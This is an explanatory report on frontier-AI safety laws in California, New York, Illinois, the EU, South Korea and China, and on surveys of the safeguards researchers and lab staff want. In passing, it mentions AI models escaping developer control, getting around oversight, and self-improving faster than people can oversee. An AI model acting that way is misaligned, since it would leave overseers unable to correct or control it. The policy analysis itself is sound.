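# Safety measures requested by AI researchers and lab staff, and their uptake in law

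## The laws, agreements and bills that matter

AI researchers and employees of AI companies have asked governments and employers for specific safeguards on the most capable AI models. They want companies to report dangerous incidents, test models before release, allow outside audits, guard models against theft, protect staff who raise concerns and keep the ability to slow development. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois passed binding laws requiring some of these safeguards. South Korea and China have binding AI rules of their own. As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on the safety of the most capable models.

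### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The US state laws define it more precisely, as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model learns from broad data, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or begins to, is a "frontier developer". The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

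Few companies can work at this scale. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine frontier-AI frameworks through June 2026, attributes this to the need to combine computing resources, technical expertise and fundraising. The same firms hold most of the safety information. A developer watches a model's behavior during training, chooses the tests and sees all the results. It may also use the model internally for months before outsiders can try it. An outside researcher can test the released product, but usually cannot inspect the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the abandoned versions or the internal records of what went wrong.

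Legislators face what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls an evidence dilemma. Regulating early may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. California's law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies some power to check it. The state's legislature had found that major developers already voluntarily published safety frameworks, their written plans for finding and reducing severe risks, but that not all of them reported enough or did so consistently. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as bioterrorism.

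### Requests, commitments, bills and laws

Requests are not binding, so a safeguard's status is **absent** if no government has adopted it, no legislator has written it into a bill and no company has agreed to it.

A **voluntary** measure is one that companies have accepted but that has no legal force. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. Five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreements for pre-release evaluation with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for giving the federal government early access to models. The White House accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. A company that breaks such a promise may be embarrassed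 or lose a contract, but it has not violated a safety statute.

A **proposed** measure is one in a bill or a draft. Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630, for example, had not become law when CSIS compared them. California's earlier and much stricter S.B. 1047 passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

An **enacted** measure has completed that process, but its duties may not take effect until a year or more after it is signed.

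Some instruments combine two of these categories. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it describes a way to meet legal duties that apply to companies whether or not they sign it. Under the state laws, a company writes its own safety framework and must then comply with it, so promises it could once have dropped quietly become legal obligations.

### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first of the three state laws, California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has the Office of Emergency Services receive incident reports and risk summaries, and leaves lawsuits to the Attorney General. The law has applied since January 1, 2026,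 and as of early December 2026 it is the only one of the three whose duties have begun.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025 and a negotiated replacement on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original article, substitutes a text close to California's law and sets an effective date of January 1, 2027. It covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will administer the law.

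Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) on July 6, 2026, Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Large frontier developers must register with the state from January 1, 2027, and must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor from January 1, 2028. Incident reporting and staff protections have no later start date, so they begin when the Act takes effect in 2027. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers the Act with the Attorney General.

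The compute and revenue thresholds are the same in all three states, and so is the central legal concept. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to cause a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
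- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes falls in share prices and harm from information that is already public in much the same form. A model that spread political manipulation on a huge scale would therefore not meet the definition unless it also led to one of the listed harms.

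The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), argues that the shared template amounts to a de facto national standard because developers release their models nationwide. But that standard rests on state law, which Congress could override, or preempt. The White House asked Congress to do so in legislative recommendations of March 2026. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three states also let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard if the state agency has designated one. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting. In Illinois, it can cover the whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits.

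### The European Union

The EU AI Act is much broader than the state laws. It regulates uses of AI, from medical devices to hiring, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. Every provider of such a model must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The law presumes systemic risk when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. It applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

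These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2, 2026, when its powers to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines began, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission exercises these powers through its European AI Office.

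In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments give companies more time to comply with the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a category based on particular uses. They do not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) explains. They also give the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

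The Act states the systemic-risk duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI supplies the detail. The Code's safety and security chapter is the part that concerns frontier models. Signing is optional. Providers that sign and follow the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, while others must show compliance in another way. The Code also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, which the American definition of catastrophic risk does not include.

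### South Korea and China

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The Act, which the Ministry of Science and ICT administers, took effect on January 22, 2026. Much of it concerns support for industry, the labeling of AI output and "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care, but it also includes safety duties for very large systems. A presidential decree sets the compute threshold for these duties at 10^26 operations, the same figure used in the United States, and adds other criteria.

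China has no single AI statute. Its main binding rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, leads their enforcement. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model or the company, and mainly regulate content, personal data and information security. They exclude systems that a developer doesn't offer to the public, so they largely don't cover unreleased models with dangerous capabilities, which are central to many of the researchers' requests.

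| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Main scope | Start | Responsible authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Enacted | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted, not yet started | Same thresholds; models with a New York connection | January 1, 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
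| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet started | Same thresholds | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Enacted | Over 10^25 operations, or by designation | August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Providers that sign | From 2025 | AI Office |
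| South Korea AI Basic Act | Enacted | Safety duties from 10^26 operations, with further criteria | January 22, 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| China Interim Measures | Enacted | Generative AI services for the public | August 15, 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | Signed September 29, 2026 | None with power to enforce it |

### How the thresholds work

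Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications that go into making a model. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs roughly 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. In that time, a developer would need about 32,000 such chips to reach the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations, and about 3,200 to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25.

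Legislators chose compute partly because developers can estimate it before training begins, so they know early which rules will apply. But compute is only a rough proxy for danger. When Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, he objected that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. California's remedy is slower because only the legislature can change the definitions, though the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from January 1, 2027.

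Outsiders also struggle to tell which developers are above the compute threshold, because developers seldom publish their training compute. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. These counts are estimates and probably miss some models.

A hypothetical company in Texas shows how the tests combine. It uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a first training run and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a further stage that rewards the model for good answers. In December 2026 it releases the model throughout the United States and the EU. Its revenue in 2025 was $400 million.

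The state laws count later training along with the first run, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which makes this a frontier model. California's basic duties apply at once, and those of New York and Illinois apply from January 1, 2027. The company is not yet a large frontier developer, because its 2025 revenue was too low. In the EU, the first run alone used eight times the threshold amount of compute. The systemic-risk duties therefore apply from release, regardless of the company's revenue.

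Now suppose that revenue for 2026 comes to $700 million. On January 1, 2027 the company becomes a large frontier developer in all three states. Illinois's audit duty begins on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, which here means January 2028. Other combinations give different results:

| Training compute | Revenue in the preceding year | State laws, once in force | EU AI Act |
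|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | $400 million | Basic duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | $700 million | Basic and heavier duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| 3 × 10^25 | $5 billion | Not covered | Systemic-risk duties |
| 5 × 10^24 | $5 billion | Not covered | General duties only, unless the Commission designates the model |

A developer's duties can also depend on who owns it, because the laws add the revenue of affiliates to its own. An independent start-up with $20 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has only the basic state duties, but it counts as a large frontier developer if a corporation with revenue in the billions controls it.

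## What researchers and lab staff have asked for

Experts were asking for many of these safeguards well before legislatures passed them. In spring 2023, more than two years before California enacted SB 53, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked specialists what "AGI labs" should do to limit the risks of their models (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The paper uses "AGI labs" for companies that openly aim to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and also for Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research.

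### Fifty practices for AI companies

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 92 people and received 51 replies. They chose sectors first, then organizations within each sector and individuals within each organization, and then added some experts from elsewhere. About half of the respondents (25) worked at AGI labs. Most of the others came from universities, think tanks and other nonprofits.

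Respondents rated short statements about what AGI labs should do on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or answered "I don't know". Of the 50 statements, 30 required an answer. The other 20 were optional and got fewer than 40 answers each.

On average across the statements, 85.2% of respondents agreed and 4.6% disagreed. A majority supported every practice except notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model. The table lists selected practices in order of mean score. The percentages include "I don't know" answers in the total, but the means exclude them.

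| Practice | Agreed | Disagreed | Mean (−2 to 2) | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 98.0% | 0% | 1.90 | 51 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 0% | 1.88 | 51 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.80 | 51 |
| Report accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs | 96.1% | 2.0% | 1.72 | 51 |
| Protect against espionage | 97.4% | 2.6% | 1.63 | 38 |
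| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92.2% | 3.9% | 1.61 | 51 |
| Publish results of internal risk assessments | 86.5% | 2.7% | 1.43 | 37 |
| Build security that eventually matches that of intelligence agencies | 88.2% | 5.9% | 1.40 | 51 |
| Keep powerful models closed unless open release is demonstrably safe | 84.3% | 13.7% | 1.25 | 51 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 78.4% | 9.8% | 1.06 | 51 |
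| Treat internal deployments like external ones | 77.8% | 8.3% | 0.97 | 36 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 72.5% | 9.8% | 0.90 | 51 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 42.1% | 13.2% | 0.44 | 38 |

Forty-seven of the 51 respondents strongly agreed that labs should assess risks before deploying a powerful model, and nobody disagreed. Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, had almost as much support.

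Support was weaker for telling governments or competitors about a company's plans in advance. Even so, only about 10% of respondents opposed notifying a state actor before deployment, and the same share opposed registering large training runs. More were neutral or unsure. Schuett and colleagues deliberately did not specify which state actor would handle registration, and they speculate that respondents did not know which would be appropriate.

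Lab employees supported some of these practices less than academics did. Their mean score for notifying a state actor was 0.55, against 1.45 among academics, and for pausing development it was 1.36, against 1.91. Across the whole list, however, lab employees gave higher average scores (1.54) than academics (1.16). The differences on individual practices were not statistically significant, but the groups were so small that only a very large difference would have been.

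The statements were short, which probably raised agreement, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. The one on audits reads: "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." Two people could both agree with it and still disagree about what the auditor may inspect or whether a bad result should block the release.

Respondents were also judging what companies should do, not what the law should force them to do. None of the 50 statements dealt with fines, legal liability or protection for whistleblowers, although one respondent proposed whistleblower protection in a free-text answer.

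At a workshop during the survey period, 21 of the invited experts discussed what was holding such practices back. Some participants pointed out that a company may be willing to give up profit for safety only if its rivals do the same. Others worried that cooperation between labs could breach antitrust law, or that plaintiffs could use a company's risk disclosures as evidence against it. A legal duty on all large developers would ease the first problem, but the antitrust and litigation risks would remain unless legislators addressed them too.

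### Later surveys

In 2024 another team asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures against four kinds of risk, judging whether each would be effective and technically feasible. The team looked for people with influential publications, leading roles in professional organizations or a record of taking part in major AI conferences, and aimed for a spread of regions and institutions.

The experts rated incident reporting and the sharing of security information highest. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% considered them effective. For measures taken before deployment, the range was 70% to 86% for risk assessments and 62% to 87% for third-party audits. The audit figures are lower than the 98% support for audits in 2023, but both results can be true because an expert may want companies to commission audits as a precaution and still doubt that an audit would do much to reduce a particular risk. At least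 91% thought the measures technically feasible, which suggests that they saw the main obstacles as commercial or political.

Both surveys predate the US state laws and the current generation of models. Newer studies have focused more on risks and responsibility than on particular safeguards. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's ratings and reasons.

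The experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments added no further safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a far higher threshold than the one in the US state laws. The percentages are averages of personal judgments, and the paper warns against reading them as real-world frequencies.

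The experts then imagined that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to about 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, and from 16.6% to about 7% for competition between developers. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the efforts, so one expert may have pictured compulsory audits and another a voluntary code. The study therefore supports safeguards in general but does not help legislators choose between them.

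For most risks, the experts assigned the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned much less to users and the general public, whom they considered the most vulnerable.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for a smaller study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, because AI systems that improve AI could speed up progress beyond what people can oversee. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

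These answers give new importance to treating internal deployments like external ones, a practice that ranked near the bottom in 2023. If the most capable models stay inside a company for long periods, a duty that begins at public release would not cover them during that time. Almost all the interviewees favored transparency measures. They disagreed about regulatory "red lines", which Field and colleagues defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if a company crosses them. Some feared that certain remedies might be worse than the problem.

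### How the choice of respondents affects the figures

Schuett and colleagues chose specialists in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledge that they probably favored people they already knew. People who have made a career in this field are likely to think that the risks of AGI are serious and that companies should do more about them. Companies were also unevenly represented among the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, with 11 from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and none from OpenAI.

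Of the 92 people invited, 41 did not reply. Fifty of the 51 respondents supported third-party audits, so even if all 41 nonrespondents had opposed them, support among everyone invited would have been 54%. Thirty-seven respondents agreed with notifying a state actor, so support among all 92 could have been anywhere from 40% to 85%. These extremes are unlikely, but they leave open whether a majority of those invited supported notification.

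A large sample does not solve this problem. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) drew on a much wider population than the safety specialists. The team collected the names of people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. About 7.6% started the survey in June and July 2024, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses, 4.3% of those invited.

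With that many answers, chance alone would shift a result of 3% by little more than half a percentage point. It is much harder to know how the 96% who did not answer differ from those who did. People with strong feelings about AI, favorable or hostile, may have been more willing to complete an unpaid questionnaire. It was also available only in English. Three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organizations, so the results are a weak guide to opinion inside AI companies.

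Field and colleagues invited 182 people to their interview study, and 10 of the 25 who took part came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Such interviews are good for learning people's reasons, but their proportions (such as "20 of 25") are not reliable estimates for the whole profession.

### What researchers have asked governments to require

The clearest set of requests addressed to governments comes from a group of prominent researchers. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal *Science* in May 2024. They argued that governments were badly prepared for AI systems that act on their own, and asked for the following:

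- **Information.** Regulators should require incident reporting, whistleblower protection and the registration of key facts about frontier systems throughout their life cycle. They should also monitor model development and the use of supercomputers.
- **Outside access.** Developers should give external auditors on-site access from the start of development, including to a model's inner workings and to fine-tuning, which means training the model further to see what it can be made to do.
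- **Burden of proof.** A developer should have to show that its plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Regulators should not presume a system safe until someone proves otherwise.
- **Liability.** Developers and owners of frontier models should answer in law for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.
- **Emergency powers.** For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, halt it in response to worrying capabilities, restrict a system's autonomy and require security that can withstand state-backed hackers.

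They also wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Until regulation was complete, they wanted companies to publish "if-then" commitments, promising specific safety measures if their models reached specific dangerous capabilities.

This program goes well beyond the 2023 list. Most of the 2023 practices left the decision with the company, which would commission the audit, read the result and choose what to do. Under the 2024 proposals, a public authority could demand evidence and stop a project. They also made registration a basic tool of regulation, although it had been one of the less popular items among the specialists a year earlier. A paper by like-minded authors can't show how many other researchers share its demands, but this one states them precisely enough to compare with a statute.

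*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026), a joint statement by researchers from many countries, reports a high level of agreement among contributors, but mainly on which scientific problems deserve work. It is more general on policy. It warns that racing to develop powerful AI may harm countries and companies alike if it means cutting corners on risk management, and notes that better technical tools do little by themselves to produce transparency, good governance or checks on power. It also says that scientists and policymakers need each other's help. A government could accept all of this without adopting any of the specific duties in the 2024 paper.

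### Requests from executives and from staff

Company chiefs have also made requests. In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed an open letter to Congress about biological weapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). Dozens of specialists in the life sciences and national security also signed the letter, which was organized by two think tanks, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress.

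The signers were concerned that AI could give more people the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Those people would still need physical material, and one way to get it is to order synthetic DNA or RNA from a company that makes it. When screening an order, the seller compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and verifies who the customer is.

Some sellers already screen orders voluntarily. The signers asked Congress to require screening across the industry, so that a buyer turned away by one company could not go to a less careful one. They also asked for a requirement that sellers keep records of orders and of the exact specifications of the materials sold, which could help investigators after an attack.

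In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would require sellers to screen orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless material. When the letter appeared in June, the bill was still moving slowly through Congress.

The new duties would fall on DNA manufacturers and would leave AI companies free to train and release models as before. The request could still be sincere, since screening would work whichever AI model a would-be attacker had used, including one whose developer ignored safety. Two manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed, so at least part of the industry that would bear the cost wants the rule. But legislators can infer little from the AI executives' support about what rules they would accept for their own companies.

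Altman has proposed rules that would apply to AI developers. In July 2026, he called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The US-led forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to encourage compliance.

Critics of such plans fear regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff needed for a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder to complete. The revenue thresholds in the US state laws partly address this objection by exempting smaller companies from the heaviest duties, but an international certification system might have no such exemption.

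Employees have more often asked for constraints on their own employers. In the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, current and former staff of leading AI companies sought protection for people who report dangers. Some lab employees also publicly supported S.B. 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including executives, signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to control the speed of AI development.

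The distinction between executives and staff matters because executives can adopt many safeguards, such as outside audits, without waiting for a law. A staff researcher usually can't, and may risk their job by pressing for them. When executives ask for legislation, their most persuasive reason is the one from the 2023 workshop, that a company can't afford costly precautions if its competitors avoid them.

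### Researchers with other priorities

Many AI researchers worry more about other problems than about catastrophic risk. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and effects on jobs (7.1%). Hype accounted for 5.1% of answers. Existential risk, meaning that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, such as human extinction, accounted for 3.4%.

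About 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When picking possible negative effects from a list, respondents most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should concentrate on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. The 3.4% figure supports this less than it seems to. The question allowed only one main worry, so a researcher who ranked extinction second would not be counted. Other categories also overlap with extinction. Another 4.0% worried mainly about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people intend, and 2.0% about superintelligent or sentient systems. "Malicious use" could include an AI-assisted biological attack, the kind of event that the US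 state laws address. The respondents were writing in mid-2024, so those who doubted that AI would soon become very powerful may have changed their minds since.

Surveys that ask directly about extinction have the opposite problem. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers to estimate the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". O'Donovan and colleagues object that the question treats researchers as forecasters and leaves no room for other ideas of the risk.

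Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* note that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded campaigns on existential risk. They suggest that the movement may have influenced the survey's framing. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, reports that some people in the AI community think the focus on existential risk draws attention away from other issues.

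This dispute is largely about which harms deserve legislators' limited time, and it affects what laws cover. Two-thirds of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their systems' real-world effects. More than 65% wanted training on publicly available text and images to require the creator's permission or let creators opt out. The EU's duties on copyright and training content partly reflect such concerns, unlike the American laws on frontier models, which define catastrophic risk narrowly.

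Still, the two sets of priorities often lead to the same safeguards. An incident-reporting system can collect cases of fraud as well as attempts to build weapons, and an independent auditor can test for bias as well as dangerous capabilities. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study also did not split clearly into two groups. When each named three top concerns, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which appeared on only 26.8% of lists. The concentration of power and disinformation came close behind.

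Open models are harder to accommodate. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so independent researchers can study it and small companies can build on it, but the developer can't withdraw it if someone discovers a dangerous use. Most of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents agreed that advanced AI models should be open-source, though the survey didn't define that term. In the 2023 survey of safety specialists, 84% wanted labs to keep powerful models closed unless they could demonstrate that release was safe enough. Seven of the 51 respondents disagreed, making this one of the most contested items in the survey.

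*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper on a leading machine-learning conference's potential role in policy, suggests that AI experts may be able to narrow such disputes by agreeing on what to measure. Their forecasts differ immensely, with some expecting AI to replace all human labor by 2027 and others expecting an important but normal technology. For open models, the emerging standard is marginal risk, the additional danger that a release creates beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Researchers who disagree about the current size of that danger can still agree to test for it before the weights become public.

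## Published safety plans and risk reports

Legislators have adopted the safety framework more widely than any other safeguard for frontier models. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found four duties in all of them: developers must adopt a framework, publish it, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce those risks.

### Thresholds and the Seoul commitments

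The "if-then" commitments that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues requested in 2024 have two parts, a threshold and a matching safeguard. A company might promise that if a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, it will not release the model until its filters reliably block such requests. Writing this down before the tests makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards, with a launch date approaching, that a bad result is tolerable.

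Companies began voluntarily publishing safety plans in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more later made the same promise.

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to state the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. Companies also agreed to seek advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. They would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

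Bengio welcomed these voluntary promises but said they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government. Shared thresholds would have held every company to the same limits, but neither the EU's Code of Practice nor the laws of California, New York and Illinois contain any.

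By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) observes that legislators were by then building these documents into reporting duties and treating them as a way to hold companies to account.

### What California requires

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The document has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

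- building national, international and industry standards into the framework
- defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
- applying safeguards in response to those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
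- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

Much of this list follows the Seoul commitments, but it omits the strongest one, a promise to withhold a model whose risks remain too high. A company must still explain how it reviews risks before release.

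The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval to make the change, so it can raise a threshold that one of its models is about to cross, as long as it publishes a reason.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report need only give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the company's website and a way to contact it. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and any other steps taken under the framework. A company can put all of this in a system card, the technical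 document that many developers already publish with a new model.

Using a model internally doesn't trigger a transparency report, because the Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Instead, a large frontier developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to see them.

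Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in March, gives its own engineers access and releases the model to customers in September. The Act does not require the company to publish anything about the model until the September release, when the public would get its first report. State officials, however, would receive at least a summary of any risk assessment covering the engineers' use of the model.

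A company may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act does not require the company to send that text to the state.

Two provisions give these documents legal force. A large frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General can also seek a fine if the developer fails to follow its own framework.

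### Differences in New York, Illinois and the EU

In New York, a framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten matters, according to the New York State Senate's text. The state's new office must agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries, and may share the summaries with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows such sharing only for incident reports and reports from staff. The New York office can also make rules, and may consider requiring further reports or publications, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks.

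Illinois requires transparency reports from 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties begin, because the General Assembly set no later date for the reports. Large developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare and check claims about models. As in New York, the state must agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster advises developers to start from the material they prepared for California or New York.

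The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to set measurable tiers for the main systemic risks, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They must add a safety margin to account for problems such as tests that understate a model's abilities. They may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

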